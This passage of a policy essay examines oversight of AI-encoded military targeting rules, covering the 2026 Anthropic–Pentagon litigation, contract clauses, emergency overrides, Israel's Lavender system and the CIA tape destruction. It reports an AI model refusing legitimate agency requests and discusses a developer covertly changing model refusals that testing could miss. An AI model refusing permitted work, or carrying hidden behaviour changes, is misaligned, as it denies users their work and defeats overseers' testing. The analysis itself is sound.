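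An inspector general investigates waste and misconduct inside a department and reports to both Congress and the department's head. Federal law bars agencies from giving inspectors general operating responsibilities, because they could not credibly audit their own decisions. An inspector general could verify that the tests took place and that the right people signed, without deciding whether 0.7 is acceptable. Their independence is also limited. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general at once, including the Defense Department's, so a single superior removed many supposedly separate checks on the same day. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

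Congress faces a firmer obstacle. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress overturn individual decisions by the executive, because Congress can change legal rights and duties only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court held that Congress may not give the power to execute a law to an official it can remove. Giving a committee chair a signing key would be open to challenge on both grounds. Congress could still write the limit of 1.1% into a statute, refuse to fund systems that exceed it, or require a waiting period before a change takes effect.

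The objection to having a court approve changes is that the Constitution limits federal judges to actual cases and controversies. Federal courts have refused to give advisory opinions since 1793, when the Supreme Court justices declined to answer President Washington's legal questions. A request to approve the value 0.7 has no opposing party. The political question doctrine, on which Judge Bates relied in the al-Awlaki case, is another obstacle.

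The strongest counterexample is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges meet in secret and usually hear only the government. Besides individual warrants, they review the general procedures agencies use to choose foreign surveillance targets, which is fairly close to reviewing an encoded rule. But judges have always issued search warrants, and they have no comparable tradition of approving attacks in war. The executive would also argue that a judge's veto over a targeting setting intrudes on the president's command of the armed forces. Congress could make a serious argument in reply, based on its power to make rules for those forces, but no court has had to choose between the two arguments in a case like this.

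The two signers whom the president cannot replace, a legislator and a judge, therefore have the weakest constitutional position. A statute could give some executive signers fixed terms and protection from dismissal, but the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to do this, notably in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020). The safer course is for Congress to name the required offices in law and regulate what happens to a key when its holder leaves. The Secretary could still dismiss a signer, but could not drop the office from the list or immediately have an aide sign instead.

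## Dividing authority between the AI developer and the government

A president can dismiss most of the officials who might have to approve a change to an encoded legal rule, but not the executives of the company that supplies the model. The developer shapes the model's behaviour in training and can restrict its uses by contract, so it may be able to obstruct a change that loosens the rule, even if every official has accepted it. In 2026 the Department of Defense and Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, fought in court after a dispute over how much of this power the company could keep.

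Two federal courts reached opposite results under different statutes. Anthropic was a party to both cases and supplied much of the technical evidence, so its claims need the same caution as the government's.

### Two restrictions and a deadline

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) sets out the history. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a person's decision.

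The department accepted these restrictions at first. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new department platform, and officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

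Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy with a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" provision in every contract through which the department buys AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of government technology, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.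 Lin pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal papers on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had written after both announcements. On 4 March Michael e-mailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract: "I think we are very close here."

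### What the company could still change

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Whether it could do so depends on what the company controls after it hands over a model. Lin described three kinds of limits, none of which would let the company do either.

| Limit | What it does in Claude Gov | What Anthropic can do after delivery |
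|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes how the model responds, including what it refuses | Nothing, until it supplies a new model |
| Monitoring | Scores prompts for risk but cannot block them | Nothing, since it cannot see the scores |
| Usage policy | Forbids two uses by contract | Rely on the contract, without being able to see or block a breach |

A deployed model does not learn from use or change on its own. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The company also cannot patch Claude as it would ordinary software, so it has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.

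Each replacement passes through the following steps:

1. Anthropic trains the new model and gives it to the department or a main contractor.
2. Cloud providers and the department test its security and behaviour, without Anthropic's supervision.
3. The testers give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with human answers.
4. The new model enters service only if it gets approval for operational use.

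The government did not rebut this evidence. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, whose inner workings are hard to inspect. It still worried that Anthropic might secretly change a model's behaviour before delivery.

That is possible in principle, and testing reduces the risk without removing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new version wrongly refuses one legitimate request in 1,000. The chance that n independent test prompts all miss the fault is

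(1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

If a model wrongly refuses one in 1,000 requests, the chance that a test finds no wrongful refusals is about 37% with 1,000 prompts and about 5% with 3,000. Users who send 20,000 requests a day would meet about 20 wrongful refusals. The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones. If a developer trained a model to refuse only requests about one country, even a very large test could miss this unless a prompt mentioned that country.

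Testers who look only for new refusals would miss old refusals that have disappeared. If the old version declined to propose a strike near a hospital and the new one proposes it, somebody has loosened an encoded legal rule, possibly by accident. Users are unlikely to complain, because the software has become more helpful. Testers therefore need to check for changes in both directions.

### Two statutes and two rulings

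Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Congress sent challenges under one of them directly to an appeals court, the D.C. Circuit. The court ruled on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
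| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest wording for what they may do | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Main reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion lawful |

The different wording explains part of the disagreement, because a domestic company that negotiates openly is hard to describe as an adversary but is plainly a "person". Before the appeal ruling, the government had already argued that the two designations were distinct actions under different statutes, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

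The judges also disagreed about which part of the technology mattered. Lin focused on the delivered model, which Anthropic cannot control, while Katsas focused on training, which shapes each version before the department receives it. He wrote that Anthropic admittedly "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. Both descriptions can be true, because a company with no control over a model it has delivered still has a great deal of control over the next version.

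The known example of a refusal is weaker evidence than Katsas's summary suggests. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Lin found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The episode shows that trained restrictions can block legitimate government work, but it is little help in predicting how Claude Gov would behave in a war.

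The two courts also described one conversation differently. According to Katsas, a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed. According to Lin's order, an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor, but the record did not show what the concern was. Lin also wrote that Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to the use.

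Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed most sharply about the government's motive, which mattered because the First Amendment forbids officials to punish a company for its speech. Lin noted that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the negotiations became public. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael complained in his memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential.

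Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's explanation, since he tied the designation to the contract term and did not ask the company to keep quiet. But the government undercut that explanation by arguing in Lin's court that Anthropic might tamper with a model whatever the contract allowed. Lin inferred that accepting the term would not have removed the supposed risk. Refusing a term is also a much better explanation for a customer's decision to stop buying than for an order that contractors end even their civilian business with the company. That order was at issue in Lin's court but was not part of the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld.

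A more lasting question is whether "otherwise manipulate" covers a developer that openly trains its product to refuse certain tasks. The neighbouring words, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", suggest hostile acts. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when the legislative record describes different threats. The industry association CCIA, which had filed a brief for Anthropic, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain. Its concern is reasonable, because other leading developers also train their models to refuse some requests. A broad reading would let the department use the threat of exclusion against any of them in a negotiation.

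### The dissent and the request for rehearing

At the hearing in May, Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, while Katsas stressed that the model was unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that Henderson dissented because Anthropic *did* fall within the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The summary probably omits the word "not" by mistake, since the reason it gives would have supported joining the majority and conflicts with her remarks at the hearing.

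On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but they make the September ruling an uncertain basis for long-term planning.

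Both rulings are in effect for now. Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order barring contractors from doing business with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The department may still keep Claude out of its own systems, including when a contractor would use it for defence work.

### What other developers have agreed to

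Much less is public about other companies' terms. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, but a buyer has a reason to say this during a negotiation. His January memorandum is stronger evidence because, if officials follow it, every new contract for AI services will contain an "any lawful use" clause, whatever else the parties agree to.

OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and included a principle of human responsibility for the use of force. He said the department already reflected both in law and policy. Amodei dismissed the deal's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater" in an internal message that the news site The Information published. He was criticizing a rival that had just won business his company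 had lost, so his verdict is weak evidence about the contract.

Altman's description raises the question of whether a contract sets its own limits or relies on those in law and policy. A clause that forbids whatever law and policy forbid gives the developer no separate limit, because the government can change its policy or reinterpret the law, but a clause that defines the forbidden use itself keeps its meaning until the parties amend it. Outsiders cannot tell which kind of clause a developer has without seeing the full contract.

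Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with the government's treatment of Anthropic and, in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

### How "any lawful use" follows the government's lawyers

An "any lawful use" clause depends on how the government reads the law, so a new opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) can widen the uses it allows without an amendment. Configuration control would not record this change, because the baseline stays the same.

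Surveillance is a realistic example. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's phone location records from a phone company. Data brokers sell similar records collected from apps. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Department of Defense, told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it buys.

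Suppose an agency's lawyers first think that the agency needs a warrant to analyse purchased location records of millions of Americans, and later decide that it does not. The effect of this change depends on the clause in the contract.

| Contract clause | Before the new opinion | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | Forbidden without a warrant | Permitted |
| No surveillance of Americans that law or policy prohibits | Forbidden without a warrant | Permitted |
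| No mass surveillance of Americans, with a definition covering purchased data | Forbidden | Forbidden until both parties amend the clause |
| Any use lawful under the interpretations in force at signing | Forbidden without a warrant | Forbidden without a warrant until both parties accept the new opinion |

The last clause addresses reinterpretation most directly, but it is hard to apply when legal opinions are secret. The parties would need a list of the interpretations in force at signing, and the company would need lawyers with the security clearances to read them. The third clause is simpler and gives the developer more influence over policy. Its terms also need careful definition, since "mass" and "surveillance" are as open to strained interpretation as "severe" was in 2002.

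Even a fixed definition would be hard for Anthropic to enforce, because the company could not see the department's prompts and might learn of a breach only from a leak. But the clause would give an honest contracting officer or analyst a written reason to object, and it would let the company decline to supply the next version. These protections are useful but much weaker than the "veto power" Hegseth described.

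Anthropic's two restrictions were also narrow. As the courts describe them, neither would have prevented the department from using Claude to help find targets for the boat strikes, as long as a person ordered each attack and the people aboard were foreigners. The restrictions did not cover the disputed question of whether an armed conflict existed. To protect against reinterpretation of the law, a developer has to predict which legal limits the government's lawyers will interpret differently.

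### Accountability, reliability and gaps in the law

The government's strongest argument concerns democratic accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress, but neither voters nor legislators chose Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a technology that operations depend on. He had filed a brief for the government, but the objection would apply equally to a company whose politics he shared, because an executive with the power to forbid an unpopular war could also use it to forbid a necessary one.

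Amodei largely accepted the principle, saying that the department makes military decisions and offering to help it move to another supplier. A company that refuses to sell for one purpose leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. The accountability argument also depends on somebody being able to hold the executive to account for what it treats as lawful. OLC wrote the August 2002 letter on waterboarding and the boat strike memo in secret, so voters could hardly judge the interpretations in them.

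However, company restrictions are an unstable substitute for public limits. Anthropic abandoned most of its own during the negotiations, and a competitor can win a contract by asking for fewer restrictions. If the department can buy a similar model without the restriction, one company's refusal mainly changes which model the department uses. A limit set by Congress could cover every supplier.

Operational reliability is a second serious concern, because soldiers who depend on a tool need to know what it will refuse. Reuters reported that Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Michael also declared that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. If his account is right, that was a bad proposal, because a company employee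 would have had to judge an urgent military request without seeing the prompts or the battlefield. The employee could have blocked a lawful defence or approved an attack for commercial reasons.

But reliability is also a reason for some restrictions. A model that attacks the wrong vehicle has failed at least as badly as one that refuses to answer. Developers know how their models behave in testing, so their warnings deserve weight, although developers may exaggerate a risk to avoid blame. The department knows the operating conditions and can test under them. Neither alone can establish that a model is ready to select human targets.

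The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not have to decide whether Claude was ready for such uses, and it stressed that the department could choose its own supplier. Lin's ruling therefore gives a developer some protection against punishment for speaking publicly, but no right to keep a customer who rejects its terms.

Gaps in the law are harder to test. A rule permitting "any lawful use" works well if the law already forbids the serious abuses, but badly if a practice is lawful only because it used to be impractical. Reading purchased records on millions of people by hand would take so many analysts that the cost of labour once imposed a limit that no statute contains. An AI model can remove this limit before Congress has debated whether to replace it.

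### A workable division

These arguments support giving the developer authority over what it promises and discloses before delivery, and the government authority over individual operations afterwards. A contract could divide the decisions as follows:

- The developer lists the kinds of requests it has trained the model to refuse and the tasks it considers unreliable, with test results.
- The department tests each version itself, keeps the previous one available and decides when to switch.
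- A restriction based on unreliability ends when the model passes a test that both sides agreed on in advance.
- A restriction based on principle has its own definition and changes only by written amendment.
- The developer has no role in approving particular missions.

Secret changes are still possible under this arrangement, so the contract should treat an undisclosed refusal as a breach and let the department inspect records of the model's training. The government should also have to tell the developer when a new legal opinion changes how it applies a restriction. It could describe the change without revealing the operation that prompted it.

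If the two sides cannot agree, the government can end the relationship through ordinary procurement. Notice & Comment pointed out that the department could have done this with Anthropic. Instead, the department ordered officials to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days. Using the ordinary process would have protected the department's freedom to choose a supplier without treating a disagreement over terms as sabotage.

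Removing a supplier also changes the legal rules built into military AI, even when nobody intends this. Drinkall's simulations suggest that a replacement for Claude could accept more or fewer civilian deaths, and the department could not tell which from an "any lawful use" clause. The department therefore needs to test and approve the substitute as it would a new version, even when it is replacing a company it no longer trusts.

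## Providing for emergencies

Testing a substitute model or collecting three signatures for a new threshold takes days or weeks, but a unit under rocket fire may have only minutes. The usual answer is to give somebody an "override", but people use that word for three different things, and each needs different safeguards.

### Three meanings of "override"

In the simplest sense, a commander overrides a machine by rejecting its recommendation. If the system proposes a strike on a truck and the commander thinks the truck is carrying water, the commander can reject the strike without changing the encoded legal rules. Nobody should need permission to stop an attack. According to Arms Control Today, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence authorization act would make this kind of control compulsory by requiring methods for intervening in or ending an engagement, and fail-safe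 mechanisms for manual control.

A commander can also reject a warning. If the system identifies a building as a hospital and the commander orders a strike anyway, the people inside lose a protection. The commander should at least have to give a written reason and get a second person's agreement.

The second meaning is a waiver, which lets officials skip a review. A weapon can then enter service sooner, but the waiver doesn't change the rules its engineers built into it.

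An emergency override in the strict sense temporarily suspends a constraint without the ordinary approval. For example, a system may normally withhold a proposed target until two analysts have confirmed it, and the override lets the target through after one has. The term "human override" in a contract could refer to any of the three, so the drafters should specify which.

### Where the law leaves room for urgency

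States wrote the law of war for emergencies and took military need into account when they agreed on its rules. A commander can therefore plead urgency only where a rule allows it.

Some rules allow no exceptions, even in an emergency. A commander may not direct an attack at civilians or order that there be no survivors, however desperate the battle. Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions prohibits murder, torture and hostage-taking "at any time and in any place whatsoever" against people who are not fighting. The necessity defence in the 2002 torture memo would have created an exception to such a ban.

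Proportionality has no emergency exception either, but urgency can change the result. Destroying a rocket launcher while it fires at a town brings a greater military advantage than destroying it in a depot, so it can justify more expected harm to civilians. The commander still has to weigh that advantage against the harm.

The rules on precautions are the most flexible. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything "feasible" to verify a target, which states generally take to mean whatever is practicable in the circumstances. Two minutes of checking may be all that is feasible under fire, but it would be far too little for an attack planned a week ahead. The article also requires a warning before attacks that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". The US Law of War Manual likewise requires feasible precautions.

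Engineers can build this flexibility into the ordinary rule. A system could require six minutes of review for a planned strike and two for a strike on a launcher that is firing, so nobody would have to suspend the rule. Only limits stricter than the law need an emergency override.

### The waiver in Directive 3000.09

The US directive on autonomous weapons allows a waiver of its senior review "in cases of urgent military need", a phrase it does not define. In August 2026, *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of directives, still showed the January 2023 version of the directive.

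The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) devotes one sentence to waiving the senior review. The under secretaries for policy, acquisition and research, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, may request the waiver, and the deputy secretary decides. The officials who may request it also conduct the review, so one who expects the others to refuse a weapon can ask the deputy secretary to waive their approval.

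| Requirement | After a waiver |
|---|---|
| Approval by three senior officials, before development and before fielding | Waived |
| Their check that the design accounts for risks to non-targets | Waived |
| Design that allows appropriate human judgment over the use of force | Still required |
| Legal review of the weapon | Still required |
| Realistic testing, including after changes | Still required |
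| Use in accordance with the law of war | Still required |

The fourth row needs some explanation. The Department of Defense expressly excluded the legal review from the waiver in the 2012 version of its directive, but dropped those words in 2023. Any argument that the deletion made the review waivable is weak, because a separate section, which the waiver does not cover, requires the armed services to conduct the review. The deputy secretary can waive only the senior officials' confirmation that it has taken place. Still, the drafters could have prevented any dispute by keeping the old wording.

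Testing is formally protected but less secure in practice. Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds.

Neither version limits how long a waiver of senior review for an autonomous weapon lasts. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security is stricter about exceptions for suppliers. The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the White House's AI policy. Agency heads may grant exceptions for at most one year, and must report each one in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

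The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver and to give the reason, the system and the "anticipated duration". The anticipated duration does not limit how long the waiver can last, and a short war could end before the notice arrives.

It is unclear whether the department has ever used the waiver. Breaking Defense (2023) gave two possible explanations for the lack of senior reviews up to 2019: no weapon had met the criteria, or the department had granted waivers to those that did.

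The case for the waiver is that three busy officials should not keep a badly needed defence out of a war. But haste also creates military risks. In his letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Gallego warned that an adversary could manipulate hastily fielded weapons to kill American troops or local civilians, and that allies would then withdraw access to their bases or airspace. Whoever judges an "urgent military need" should weigh these risks too.

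The waiver also does not help a commander in the middle of a battle. It concerns the development and fielding of weapons, and commanders may not modify an exempt weapon to operate outside its exemption without the senior approval.

### Israel's orders after 7 October 2023

The best-documented case of a military loosening its targeting limits in an emergency began within hours of the Hamas-led attack on Israel. By Israeli counts, the attackers killed 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages. For *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), New York Times reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, and dozens of victims of strikes in Gaza. They found that Israel's military leadership issued an order loosening the limits at 1 p.m. on the day of the attack, effective immediately.

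The order let mid-ranking officers strike a wide range of military targets even if doing so risked killing up to 20 civilians, according to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. The Jerusalem Post, summarizing the same investigation, reports that some strikes had previously been allowed only if the military expected no civilian casualties. In others, officers could risk five civilians, and on rare occasions ten.

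Country News also reports that the high command approved a few strikes that it knew would put as many as 100 civilians at risk, and that the military removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger. Removing the daily limit may matter more than it seems. If officers order 50 strikes in a day and each puts 20 civilians at risk, they endanger 1,000 people without exceeding the limit per strike.

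The effect of a casualty limit also depends on how officers estimate the number of civilians at risk. JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* also reports that the military used contested methods to assess this risk and struck targets with less intelligence than before. If a method detects only half the people in a building, a limit of 20 permits a strike that endangers 40. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* documents 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. This count suggests that high tolls were not rare, though it does not show how many deaths officers had expected.

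Software supplied many of the targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described an AI system that marked suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* reports that the system flagged as many as 37,000 people, and that early in the war the army gave officers broad approval to adopt its lists without thorough checks. Fortune (2024), citing the same investigation, gives a limit of 15 or 20 bystander deaths for each junior operative, close to the figure the Times later reported. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) adds that human reviews reportedly took as little as 20 seconds.

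Checking all 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 3,700 hours at six minutes each. Working ten hours a day, 37 analysts could complete the six-minute checks in ten days. Six minutes may still be too little, but these figures suggest that a shortage of time does not fully explain the short reviews. One of Abraham's sources, quoted by Common Dreams, gave a different reason, saying it was not worth investing "manpower and time" in checking a suspected junior militant.

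The sources also accepted that the system was right only about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it did not belong to the groups' military wings. Common Dreams quotes a commentator who calculated that if 20 civilians die for each target, 95% of the dead are civilians. The arithmetic is right, but the figure applies only if every strike killed the maximum allowed.

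Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that such tools are not necessarily immoral and could be a useful starting point if enough analysts then examined each person and location. In that case the harm came less from the list than from permission to act on it with so little further analysis.

Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that the Israeli military did not deny that Lavender exists. The military described the system's data as advisory and said people made the key decisions. It also said it does not carry out strikes when the expected collateral damage is excessive in relation to the military advantage. It told the Times that its conduct complied with the law, and a senior officer said the leadership had changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat.

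This reply is partly right, because the law sets no maximum number of civilian deaths. A limit of 20 therefore does not prove that any given strike was unlawful, or that anyone weighed the harm. Twenty deaths are much harder to justify when the target is a junior fighter than when it is a senior commander. The existential threat could explain an order issued within hours of the attack, but not the military's frequent failure to review civilian harm after strikes, which The Jerusalem Post also reported.

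Both investigations relied heavily on unnamed sources, though their agreement on a limit of about 20 makes that figure more credible. Neither established that anyone edited a number in the software. The reported changes were orders about who could approve a strike, how many civilians it could endanger and how carefully officers had to check a name. Configuration control limited to the software would not have recorded any of these orders.

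### Designing an emergency override

Hospitals have a similar problem, because their computers restrict which staff can open a patient's record. With "break-glass" access, named after the glass panel over a fire alarm, a doctor without permission can declare an emergency, type a reason and open the record at once. The system logs the access and alerts a privacy officer, who later checks whether the emergency was real.

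Break-glass access works less well for targeting. A doctor who uses it to open a record is usually trying to help that patient, whereas the people endangered by a looser targeting rule have no one to represent them when the decision is made. Reviewers can later punish misuse but cannot undo a strike, and if nobody conducts the review, the access is effectively unrestricted. A targeting override therefore also needs to expire automatically.

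An emergency override temporarily permits something the rules otherwise forbid, so the stricter rule applies again when the override expires. The system should automatically return to the last approved setting when time runs out, since people in a crisis may forget to switch the override off.

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that emergency powers should become harder to keep the longer they last. After a terrorist attack, the president could act alone only until Congress had time to vote. A simple majority could then extend the powers for two months, and each further two months would take a larger majority, rising to 60%, then 70%, then 80%. This would let a minority end an emergency that everyone else had grown used to.

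Ackerman's scheme offers little protection at the start of an emergency. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorized the use of force by 98 to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House, so even the 80% requirement would have made no difference. The requirement would matter months later, once fear had faded and legislators disagreed.

### An invented timeline

Rockets start hitting a base at 13:00 on a Monday. The targeting software normally proposes a launcher as a target only after two analysts have confirmed it. The base commander suspends the second confirmation for launchers that have just fired within 15 kilometres of the base. The ban on attacking civilians, the list of protected sites and the casualty estimate all stay in force.

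| Time | Who must approve | Override ends |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 13:00 | The base commander, with a written reason | Tuesday, 13:00 |
| Tuesday, 13:00 | The commander's superior and a judge advocate from another command | Thursday, 13:00 |
| Thursday, 13:00 | Three of the five ordinary signers | Day 14 |
| Day 14 | Four of the five | Day 30 |
| Day 30 | Nobody can extend it | |

At 09:00 on Tuesday, the system warns that the override will end in four hours, so that it does not lapse unnoticed during a battle. If nobody approves an extension, the system requires the second confirmation again from 13:00.

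The later review should start before the emergency is over. Suppose the software proposed 30 launchers on the first day, each after a single confirmation. By Thursday a second analyst has examined all 30 and found that three were ordinary trucks. When the signers decide whether to continue the override, they know that one in ten was wrong. If the review is not finished, they should not be able to extend the override.

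Without a further rule, the commander could let the override lapse on Tuesday and start a new one an hour later. Any new override of the same constraint within 30 days should therefore count toward the original time limit. A unit that loses its connection is a harder case, because its software cannot receive Tuesday's approval. The unit could carry one 24-hour extension that the superior and the judge advocate have signed in advance. After that, the software would again require the second confirmation.

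The supplier should have no role in any of these steps. In its June memorandum, the White House told agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

Requiring four signatures instead of three adds little protection if the same superior can replace all five signers. In that case, the final deadline on day 30 is a better protection, because the base must then file an ordinary change request. That request needs only three signatures, but it also requires the testing and legal assessment that the override skipped.

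A casualty limit calls for a narrower exception. A senior officer can approve a single strike above the limit after seeing the target and the casualty estimate, and the limit still applies to every other strike. Israel's high command reportedly approved each of its largest strikes in this way. Under the 1 p.m. order, by contrast, mid-ranking officers could risk up to 20 civilians in one strike after another.

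### Whether to build an override at all

The argument against any override is that people come to rely on an exception once they have it. Mora described this tendency among interrogators as "force drift". The Israeli figures fit it, since risking ten civilians had been rare before one order allowed mid-ranking officers to risk twenty. An override also gives a rogue insider or an enemy hacker another way to loosen the rules. Without an override, a commander who wants a looser rule has to persuade other people first.

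People with a lawful and urgent reason to act will look for another way if the system blocks them. They may borrow a colleague's password, pass coordinates by radio or use an older weapon with no encoded limits. The strike then goes ahead without the casualty estimate, the list of protected sites or a record of who decided. An override at least suspends only one rule and keeps the others in force.

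Each argument is convincing for a different kind of rule. No lawful emergency requires an attack on civilians, so an override of the ban on such attacks could only help someone commit a crime, and designers should leave it out. But a commander may sometimes have to skip a second confirmation or a minimum review time to save lives, and can do so lawfully.

Even for those rules, someone has to monitor how often commanders use the override. If a unit invokes it most weeks, either the ordinary rule is too strict or the commander is abusing the exception. Under a quota of, say, three activations a year, an outside reviewer would have to find out which. The fourth activation should still work, since the rocket attack may be real, but it should end after six hours instead of 24.

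## Keeping a record of changes that cannot be quietly altered

An outside reviewer who counts how often a unit uses its override needs a record that the unit cannot edit. So does anyone who later investigates who lowered a threshold and why. The CIA's destruction of its interrogation tapes shows that investigators can lose evidence when the people it might incriminate control it.

### The tapes the CIA destroyed

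In 2002 the CIA filmed its interrogations of two prisoners, Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. Intelligence officials told the Sun Journal that the tapes were meant to document any confessions and serve as an internal check on the interrogators. The CIA Inspector General's *Special Review* (2004) counted 92 tapes, 12 of which showed the harsh techniques.

An agency lawyer watched the tapes in late 2002 to compare them with the Justice Department's August 2002 opinion and with the written reports to headquarters. He found no deviation from either, according to the passage of the review quoted in the ACLU's *Chronology of Videotapes* (2009). The inspector general's staff watched the tapes in May 2003 and found that interrogators had poured large volumes of water continuously, unlike the method in the opinion. They also found 11 blank tapes and a 21-hour gap that included two waterboard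 sessions.

Jose Rodriguez, head of the CIA's clandestine service, had the tapes destroyed on 9 November 2005. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) links the timing to Senator Carl Levin's proposal for an independent commission, which had renewed calls inside the agency to destroy the tapes. John Rizzo, the acting general counsel, had warned colleagues about the proposal on 31 October, according to the Open Society Foundations' *Three Things You Didn’t Know Are in the CIA Torture Report*.

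Nobody can now watch the tapes to settle the disagreement between the lawyer and the inspector general, or examine the blank ones to see whether someone had erased them. Cables and logs survive, but the inspectors found the 21-hour gap by comparing them with the tapes, and later investigators could not repeat that comparison.

Outsiders had trouble learning even how many tapes there had been. In 2007, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported two in its headline, *2 interrogation tapes destroyed by CIA in 2005*. In March 2009, the government put the number at 92 in a letter to a court hearing an ACLU lawsuit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA destroyed 92 tapes of terror suspects*. The 9/11 Commission had formally requested such material, and its staff were surprised to learn that the tapes had existed, according to Truthdig's *CIA Withheld and Destroyed ‘Severe Interrogation’ Tapes*.

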